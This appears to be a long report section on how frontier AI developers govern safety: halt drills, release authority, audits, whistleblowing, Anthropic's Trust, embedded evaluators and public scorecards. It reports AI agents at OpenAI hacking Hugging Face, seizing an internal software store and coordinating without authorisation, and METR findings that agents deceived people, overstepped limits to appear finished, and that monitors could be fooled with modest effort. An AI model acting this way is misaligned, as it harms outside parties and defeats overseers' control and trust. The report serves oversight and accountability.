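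Incidents during tests belong in these records too. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's reporting duty covers only certain events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach happened during a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under that wording.

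### Drills and measures

An assessor should first ask for the complete response times of real alerts. The record should include the slowest cases, because an average can hide one dangerous delay. It should divide each case into four parts: from the activity to the alert, from the alert to a person, from that person's first look to a decision, and from the decision to the halt. In the case Rein cites, such a record would show that faster detection was not the priority.

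The assessor could then give on-call staff a disguised version of the 27 June alert. They would see unusual traffic from a hacking test, find a plausible innocent explanation, and have 30 minutes to decide. If different shifts reach different decisions, the escalation rule is too vague. The assessor should sometimes run the exercise when a halt would delay a launch, and staff should not know in advance that it is a drill.

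The company should also measure how often its alerts are false. If its agents perform a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 sets off a false alert of the highest severity, staff will receive ten such alerts a day. Spending the full 30 minutes on each would take five hours, so staff will be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly. The company should therefore have someone outside the on-call team review a sample of dismissed alerts and report how many deserved a halt.

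To test the halting system, the assessor could choose a model, ask for a list of every running copy, and compare the list with independent records of chip use. The company might fail to stop any copy missing from the list. The company could also switch off its control system in part of the research environment and check that the models there stop. OpenAI says Control Room is designed to behave this way, and a test would take less than a minute once set up.

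Another drill would measure the cleanup. Testers would plant a known number of extra accounts, copied passwords and hidden programs in a research cluster, then ask responders to remove everything a rogue agent might have left. If responders found only 18 of the 20 planted items, the company would know that its cleanup was incomplete, even though every model had stopped.

An assessor should ask how long the company took to notify affected outsiders, measured both from the start of the incident and from when the company found evidence of its connection to it. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the same day it found such evidence, but this was nine days after the break-in began, and Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion and cut off the agents' access. The assessor should also check whether the company can reach its main suppliers and testing partners at night.

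The assessor should also read the approvals for recent restarts. Each should include the suspected cause, the evidence that the repair addresses it, and the sign that would trigger another halt. Someone with no stake in meeting the project's deadline should have signed each approval. If the company still doesn't know the cause, it should say so in the approval and list the extra restrictions that will apply until it finds out.

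## Who decides, and who can overrule them?

On-call staff at OpenAI can stop a dangerous experiment, but they can't call off a product launch. Senior leaders make that decision, and they usually want to launch. How much a safety framework restrains them depends largely on who else sees the evidence in time and whether that person can say no without serious personal consequences.

### One release at OpenAI

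Suppose a new model exceeds OpenAI's warning scores for cyberattacks, and the company hopes to launch it within weeks. Staff put the test results in a Capabilities Report and the case for the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and can consult outside experts. It then recommends a launch, asks for more tests, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

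Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group only advises, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and provides its staff and money. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This prevents the group from blocking a launch by failing to reach a conclusion, but it also lets a chief executive who expects unwelcome advice decide without asking for it.

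The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release, and the terms it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025 included a power to halt one. But the framework requires no board vote before a launch, so the directors have to notice a problem and step in. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical two days before launching it. Directors who had followed the evidence since 7 August could have formed a view before the launch, but two days was very little time for the others.

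### One release at Anthropic

Anthropic assesses most of its risks in a report that it publishes every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the analysis is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors, receive the report, the internal criticism and the decision only afterwards. When a launch falls between two reports, the officer still has to approve it, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed.

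Anthropic's policy gives the board and the Trust a veto in one case. Both must explicitly approve the risk report if a major reason for going ahead is that rivals' models already pose similar risks, so Anthropic's model adds little danger. A veto is sensible here, since a company under competitive pressure can nearly always make that argument. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards after a rival's release, under certain conditions, but it doesn't require board approval.

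The weak point of Anthropic's veto is that the officer interprets the policy, and so has a large say in whether the argument counts as "major". The same person proposes changes to the policy, approves releases and receives reports of breaches. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder is harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee, but has as much at stake in the company's success as the chief executive. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

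| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | Internal experts, in a risk report |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues and usually some outsiders |
| Decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can block or reverse | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Board and Trust, whose approval is necessary if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |
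| Changes the framework | Leadership, on the group's advice | Board, after consulting the Trust |

The last row is important because an OpenAI executive can change an inconvenient rule unless the board objects, while Anthropic's executives need the board's agreement first.

Other developers have published simpler arrangements. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, plans for dangerous models go to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team approves a model or asks for more work. xAI's 2025 framework provides for "risk owners", each responsible for a particular danger. All three leave the decision with management. Google DeepMind also answers to its parent company, Alphabet, which could overrule its decision to release a model or to withhold one. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so any director who wanted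 to overrule him would need his support to stay on the board.

### Three lines of defence

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI companies a framework that banks and many other firms use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the researchers and product managers who build an AI model and must also manage the risks they create. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who support these teams and challenge their judgement. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of the first two lines and reports directly to the board.

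For example, a product team might report that its classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests. A risk specialist should ask who wrote those requests, and an auditor would later check whether anyone asked this before the launch and how the company responded to a bad answer. Most directors work part-time and get their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee, so Schuett regards internal audit as an ally the board needs inside the company.

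In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit, but that result rests on managers' impressions. Schuett later warned, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), that audits add friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice.

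Every developer has people in the first line. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and the head of safety serve as the second line, although the group is made up of company leaders, some of whom may also be responsible for the products under review. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer challenges other teams' work but also approves releases, so the officer is partly checking decisions they helped make.

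Neither Anthropic's framework nor xAI's provides for an internal audit unit that reports to the board. Anthropic comes closer, because it conducts regular internal reviews and has an outside party check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. That check does not cover the quality of its decisions, so the company could pass by holding every required meeting even if it reached the wrong conclusion. xAI's 2025 framework provides for risk owners, who belong to the first line, but not for any internal audit unit. Schuett found in 2022 that large technology companies such as Alphabet had internal audit teams, but that these teams often neglected the risks of AI to society.

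Cost does little to justify this gap. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Governance audits are the cheapest, delay launches the least and stay valid the longest, because a company's decision-making rules change much more slowly than its models. Yet in December 2025 the paper found little evidence that developers obtained this kind of assurance.

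### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report and added that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a share offering. OpenAI then denied disbanding the team, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

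The two accounts agree on the most important fact, that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate dangers. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists. Constantin argued that no single team now has an overview of all the dangers, and OpenAI's answer is in effect that one person has it.

One good reason to divide the work is that a biologist who sits with the people building biology safeguards will hear about problems sooner than one in a separate department. But the dangers interact, since a model that escapes its sandbox also threatens the biologist's safeguards. Someone needs the time and authority to combine warnings from different teams, which no one did before the Hugging Face breach.

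Whether Jain can do this depends on details OpenAI's statement left out. A head of safety whose staff reads all the evidence can replace most of what a central team did, but one who receives three separate summaries will probably miss the connections between them. An outsider could learn a lot by asking who wrote the combined assessment for Astra, and whether Jain can take a disagreement to the board without the chief executive's permission.

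It would also help to know how much money, staff and computing power Jain controls. OpenAI's framework leaves decisions about resources to its leadership, and under Anthropic's policy the Responsible Scaling Officer is meant to see that they are "sufficient". Neither document sets a minimum, although Anthropic's 2025 security standard set one for security staff. A promised share isn't enough by itself. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of highly capable AI, and it dissolved the team ten months later. Yearly figures for the resources safety teams actually used would be better evidence.

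### Who hears about a breach

An employee who believes Anthropic has broken its own safety policy can report it anonymously or by name. The report can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the report concerns the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

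Anthropic revised its detailed policy on these reports in February 2026 and published it in March. It says the new version adds reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It has also promised that its contracts will not stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees provide another check, because they receive the full, unredacted risk reports and can compare them with the public versions. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share the full reports with all staff who had regular clearance, so fewer people can now make that comparison.

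AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, pointed out that what appears to be an earlier version of the policy covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. This limit has become more important since February, when Anthropic replaced many fixed requirements with public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. A bad decision is less likely to count as a breach when a policy leaves more to executives' judgement. OpenAI's framework is broader because employees can raise concerns about how the company carries it out as well as about violations, but it doesn't promise that the board will hear those concerns.

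The law protects some whistleblowers, but a company's own reporting channel can work faster. To judge such a channel, an assessor could ask how many reports it received, how long each took to resolve, and how many of the people who gave their names still worked at the company a year later. Zero reports could mean either that nothing was wrong or that nobody trusted the channel.

### How strong is Anthropic's Trust?

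Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public mission against investors' financial interests. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) gives that mission as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This legal form makes it harder for investors to sue over a costly safety decision, but it doesn't force the directors to make one. Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of share. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the five trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove directors.

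Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 29 April 2026, gave the Trust a larger role in safety decisions. The trustees can now request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic must get their approval for its choice of reviewers and brief them regularly. In October, the four trustees were a global health expert, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, a national security expert and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who had just joined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with these backgrounds can ask hard questions but will often need an independent specialist to judge the answers, so they have good reason to use their new powers.

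However, the advice may come too late to affect a launch. The Trust receives a risk report only after the executives have made their decision. Reviewers receive it up to a week later and then have 30 days to comment, so their verdict could arrive 37 days after the Trust gets the report. Anthropic hopes to hold the review earlier. Until it does, the Trust influences most launches mainly through its power to choose directors.

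The Trust elects four of the seven directors, so its choices form a majority when every seat is filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of those four seats was empty in early October. The Trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November added another complication. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says that the seven founders hold special stock that carries 50.1% of the shareholder vote and lets them elect three directors. The Trust still elects four, but its control over one of those seats is limited. If it nominates someone for that seat, or removes the occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees. The Trust and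 the founders can therefore each choose three directors freely, and employees may decide who fills the seat that makes a majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust. loops found nothing in Anthropic's pre-listing charter that would let shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by publishing the agreement, which would reveal no technical secrets.

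### What happens under commercial pressure

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that people still dispute what caused the crisis, so it doesn't show how a board would fare in a clear dispute about safety. But a legal power can evidently fail within a week if staff won't work for the people who use it. Anthropic's employee vote makes this kind of staff power part of the company's formal rules.

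Outside shareholders can't easily vote Anthropic's founders out while the founders stay united. The pressure is more likely to be financial. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to net about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private sale, and that some of the buyers were its own suppliers, including Google with about $10 billion and Broadcom with about $1 billion. Mowshowitz put the company's cash before the listing at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The combined $248 billion would cover less than a third of those commitments. The payments are presumably spread over years, but many would continue during a long pause. The value of employees' shares would probably fall during that time, which would give the employees who may decide the seventh seat a financial reason to want the pause to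 end.

### Should the chief executive have the last word?

Giving one person the final say makes it clear who is responsible. Critics of layered risk management complain that dividing authority among several people leaves nobody really in charge. A chief executive can also act on a decision at once, by moving engineers to security work or taking chips away from a training run. Part-time directors know less about the models and could block a release that would help defenders, or approve a dangerous one because a presentation reassured them.

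The chief executive has promised growth to investors, gets advice from people whose careers depend on the chief executive, and sets the budget of the teams that might object. When the board hears about a release decision only afterwards, as it normally does at Anthropic, its review may come too late to affect that release, though it can improve the next one.

Most arguments for a single decision-maker are about being able to stop quickly, and they are much weaker for releasing a model quickly, since a week's delay is rarely a disaster. A developer could therefore let the chief executive or the head of safety stop a release alone, but require a committee of independent directors to approve any model that crosses its highest capability threshold. The committee should have the full evidence, and advice from a specialist it has chosen, at least a week before the launch, and the company should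 treat a lack of response from the committee as a refusal. The most convincing evidence that the committee had real power would be that it had delayed a launch against the chief executive's wishes and its members were still serving a year later.

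## How can outsiders check a developer's claims?

A developer's board relies on what executives tell it, and the public relies mostly on what the developer publishes. Outsiders can check both accounts, but how much they can establish depends on how much access the developer gives them. They can read its documents, test a model that is already on sale, test one before its release, work inside the company, or carry out a full audit. Only the first two are normally possible without the developer's permission.

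### From documents to early access

Readers of a risk report can judge whether the evidence, if accurate and complete, would support the conclusion. That can be enough to find a serious problem. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, it objected to the staff survey and to a gap in the reasoning, since AI might speed up research substantially before it could take over the work entirely. Readers can also compare an old framework with a new one and notice when the developer has removed a promise.

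But a reader can't tell what the company left out. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the company's internal version but had no other evidence, and they call their review relatively lightweight. If Anthropic had omitted an incident from that version, the reviewers would have had little chance of noticing.

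Outsiders can test a released model to learn at least some of what it can do and whether a particular jailbreak works. But they see only the customer's version, usually with safeguards on and the full written reasoning hidden, and they get access no earlier than criminals do. Published weights remove most of these limits. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations. METR produced three of them without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models with public weights. It worked with the developer on every closed model on the list.

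Access before release lets outsiders find a problem while the company can still fix it. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Outside teams tested GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning laboratory work, and hacking. Outsiders often tested the final version, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow because a model can do damage during internal use, much of the risk depends on the company's monitors and procedures, and the model may recognise the test.

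The events of June 2026 support Apollo's argument. METR published its predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and that day or the next, agents at OpenAI took control of the company's internal software store. Even a perfect evaluation of Sol would have revealed nothing about the store, the agents' message board, or the unreleased research model that later did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

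### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026, after an exercise that ran from February to March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information such as how staff used the models. METR assessed whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission.

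METR divided the question as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence for each.

METR tested the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

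To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from system cards, companies' private disclosures and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a rogue model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors can read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught the plan almost at once if they had been reading the researcher's notes in the same way. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

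METR found it plausible that agents had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, as METR explained in a thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This approval step protects real secrets, but a company could also use it to withhold embarrassing evidence. METR's summary describes the monitoring systems as "of variable quality" without ranking the companies, so a reader can't tell whose were worst.

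That summer's breach at Hugging Face partly tested METR's conclusions. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so it was not quite a rogue deployment, but the agents worked together for weeks in ways nobody had authorised. They left plenty of evidence, and OpenAI's staff found the intrusion into the software store as soon as they investigated it properly. This fits METR's view that agents could not survive an active investigation. But that finding is reassuring only if the company investigates, and METR's access could not guarantee that it would.

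METR considers this kind of periodic assessment more promising for misalignment than assessing each model separately at launch. I agree with the reasoning for internal risks, because the monitors and habits METR examined belong to the company and outlast any one model.

### One week at OpenAI

After the breach, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They spent six days on site at OpenAI, which supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning and arranged conversations with staff. OpenAI had the right to redact their report. The investigators took no payment, which is METR's standard policy.

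OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would cover only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check the report's claims.

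The investigation covered one week and left out the missed warnings of May and June, which reflect worst on OpenAI. It is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but almost no evidence of how well the company responded. METR and Redwood stated these limits openly, so readers should not mistake their account for a general clearance.

OpenAI still made a concession when it let outsiders read the raw reasoning of a model it never intended to release, and let them publish an account of serious misbehaviour that the company could not write itself. A second investigation with the same access, starting on 12 May, would have answered most of the remaining questions.

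### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with this access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

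According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, METR's six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

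These terms are much better than the earlier ones. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The researchers made only minor changes after the company's comments and kept all their conclusions.

In November, METR published the results of its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the post, which is broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

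That concern is legitimate, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could serve as instructions for its rivals. But withholding those details leaves readers with METR's conclusions and little of the evidence behind them. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to state its main conclusions about risk, including its disagreement with Anthropic over whether the models might have crossed the early-warning threshold. This suggests that Anthropic was not seeking only praise.

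Formal rights are evidently a poor guide to how much the public will learn. Anthropic held a veto over the October review but removed nothing, perhaps because the review was lightweight and contained few secrets. Deeper reviews contain more material to redact. The narrow redaction categories will have worked if METR can publish evidence from inside the company that embarrasses Anthropic without helping its competitors.

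### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
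| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitors later | Samples of the model's versions, its training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
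| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers on site who use Goodfire's own analysis software |

The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can redact the evidence for that finding.

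*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. OpenAI also decides on requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

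Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has power over the company. The public won't see them, even though the main model in the Hugging Face breach was also used only internally.

Critics have focused on access to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms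 it or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

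The critics are right that informal conversation is important. OpenAI's on-call staff knew things about the agents' message board that their leaders did not. An assessor who could read staff messages in June might have learned these things, but one who needed approval for each conversation would first have had to know whom to ask.

An assessor with access to transcripts can still miss serious misconduct. Suppose a training run produces a million transcripts, and ten show such misconduct. An assessor who reads 1,000 transcripts at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the ten (1 − 0.999¹⁰). The company's monitoring records help, but they omit whatever its monitors missed. METR therefore needs to search the whole run with its own methods, and OpenAI's terms let METR design searches and experiments within the access it has.

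Goodfire differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its help may make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should give its public findings less weight as an independent check.

### Are the evaluators independent?

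Gyges (2026) made the most direct criticism of these arrangements in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before METR's team started at Anthropic on the new terms. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The criticism applies equally to METR's part in the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI set the period and controlled the access.

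METR itself discloses much of the evidence for the first point. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that accountants would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited, and thinks METR would probably fail such a standard.

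METR's funding gives it some independence from the companies it evaluates. It relies on donations, takes no payment for its risk assessments, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It also publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove. But companies give it free use of their models, and it couldn't do its most important work if they stopped giving it access. An evaluator in that position might soften a conclusion to keep its access, even if the companies don't pay it.

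Anthropic expanded METR's access after METR's critical review in May, and METR still publicly disagreed with the company in November. This is reassuring because it shows that at least one company tolerated METR's criticism, though Anthropic did not have to delay a model because of either review.

Gyges' third point is harder to answer because it would hold even if every evaluator were honest. Anthropic chose to give METR access and could presumably end the arrangement. Its Trust must now approve outside reviewers for risk reports, but nobody outside the company can insist that METR stay. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report faces a difficult choice between disclosing everything now and keeping the access it needs for later evaluations.

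Deep access also creates a security risk. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. Still, an organisation that knows the secrets of several frontier developers is an attractive target, so assessors have good reason to work on the developer's premises and equipment.

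### What a full audit would add

None of these arrangements amounts to a full audit. Financial auditors work to a published standard, decide which records to examine, and give an opinion on a full year's accounts. The law also restricts their ties to the client. An equivalent audit of an AI developer could establish whether the company followed its own rules in every case during the year, including cases it never disclosed publicly. It would cover alerts that staff dismissed, models used internally without a review, and exceptions granted shortly before a launch.

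An audit could not establish that the company's models are safe, because there is no agreed standard for acceptable risk or adequate testing. Access also would not make up for evaluators' lack of skill. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

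Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, but companies could adopt some of an audit's features much sooner. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

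A developer could make such an arrangement much stronger by signing a contract that lasts at least a year and that the developer can end only for a stated cause, such as a leak. The assessor should choose at least some of the questions and the period they cover, and should be able to ask any employee for an interview. The contract should also limit how long the developer can delay publication of a report, because a two-week delay has a different effect from one that lasts until after the next launch.

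The assessor could publish a short log listing every request for access, the date it was answered and the reason for any refusal. Transluce's terms already allow most of this. Outsiders could use several such logs to compare companies, even when the findings were heavily redacted.

### What public scorecards grade

Few people have time to read a dozen frameworks and risk reports, so several organisations grade developers on the public evidence. The best-known grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence on each company and grade each domain from A to F. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades.

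| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
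| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The letter grades leave out some detail. A B− starts at 2.7, so Anthropic missed it by 0.04, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its drop to a C may reflect a small change. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the seven experts behind a D+ roughly agreed or whether some gave a C and others an F.

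Large changes in rank are easier to interpret than small ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh and Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. The industry as a whole was weakest on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling very advanced AI.

The index grades conduct as well as documents, but only conduct that outsiders can see. It includes safety benchmark results, for example, and the reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement even though its written whistleblowing policy was reasonable. Z.ai had not published a safety framework but received a D− in that category, largely because of the rules it faces in China.

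Some of the evidence comes from the companies' own survey answers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI answered a question about outside testing by naming government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Readers can check with those organisations that the tests took place, but it is much harder to find out whether the testers had enough time or whether their findings changed anything.

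The 2026 edition shows how much a careful scorecard can miss. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with external testers. OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet by then, but the reviewers had no way to know. Their grade was a reasonable judgement of a public record that was badly incomplete.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, takes a narrower approach. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Fixed weights make it easier to see why one framework scores higher than another, whereas the Future of Life Institute's reviewers can each weigh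 the evidence differently.

SaferAI's study grades what a company's framework commits it to do, so a company could score well without following it. The grades also become outdated when a company rewrites its framework, as Anthropic did two months after the study appeared.

In 2024 the Centre for the Governance of AI published a grading rubric for AI safety frameworks. Its seven criteria and 21 indicators cover whether a framework would keep risks low if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell. Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. The rubric is meant for others to apply through surveys, expert panels or audits, and was published without grades for any company. Auditors could use it to measure a company's conduct, but a panel that has only public documents will mostly be grading the company's promises.

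### Two verdicts on Anthropic

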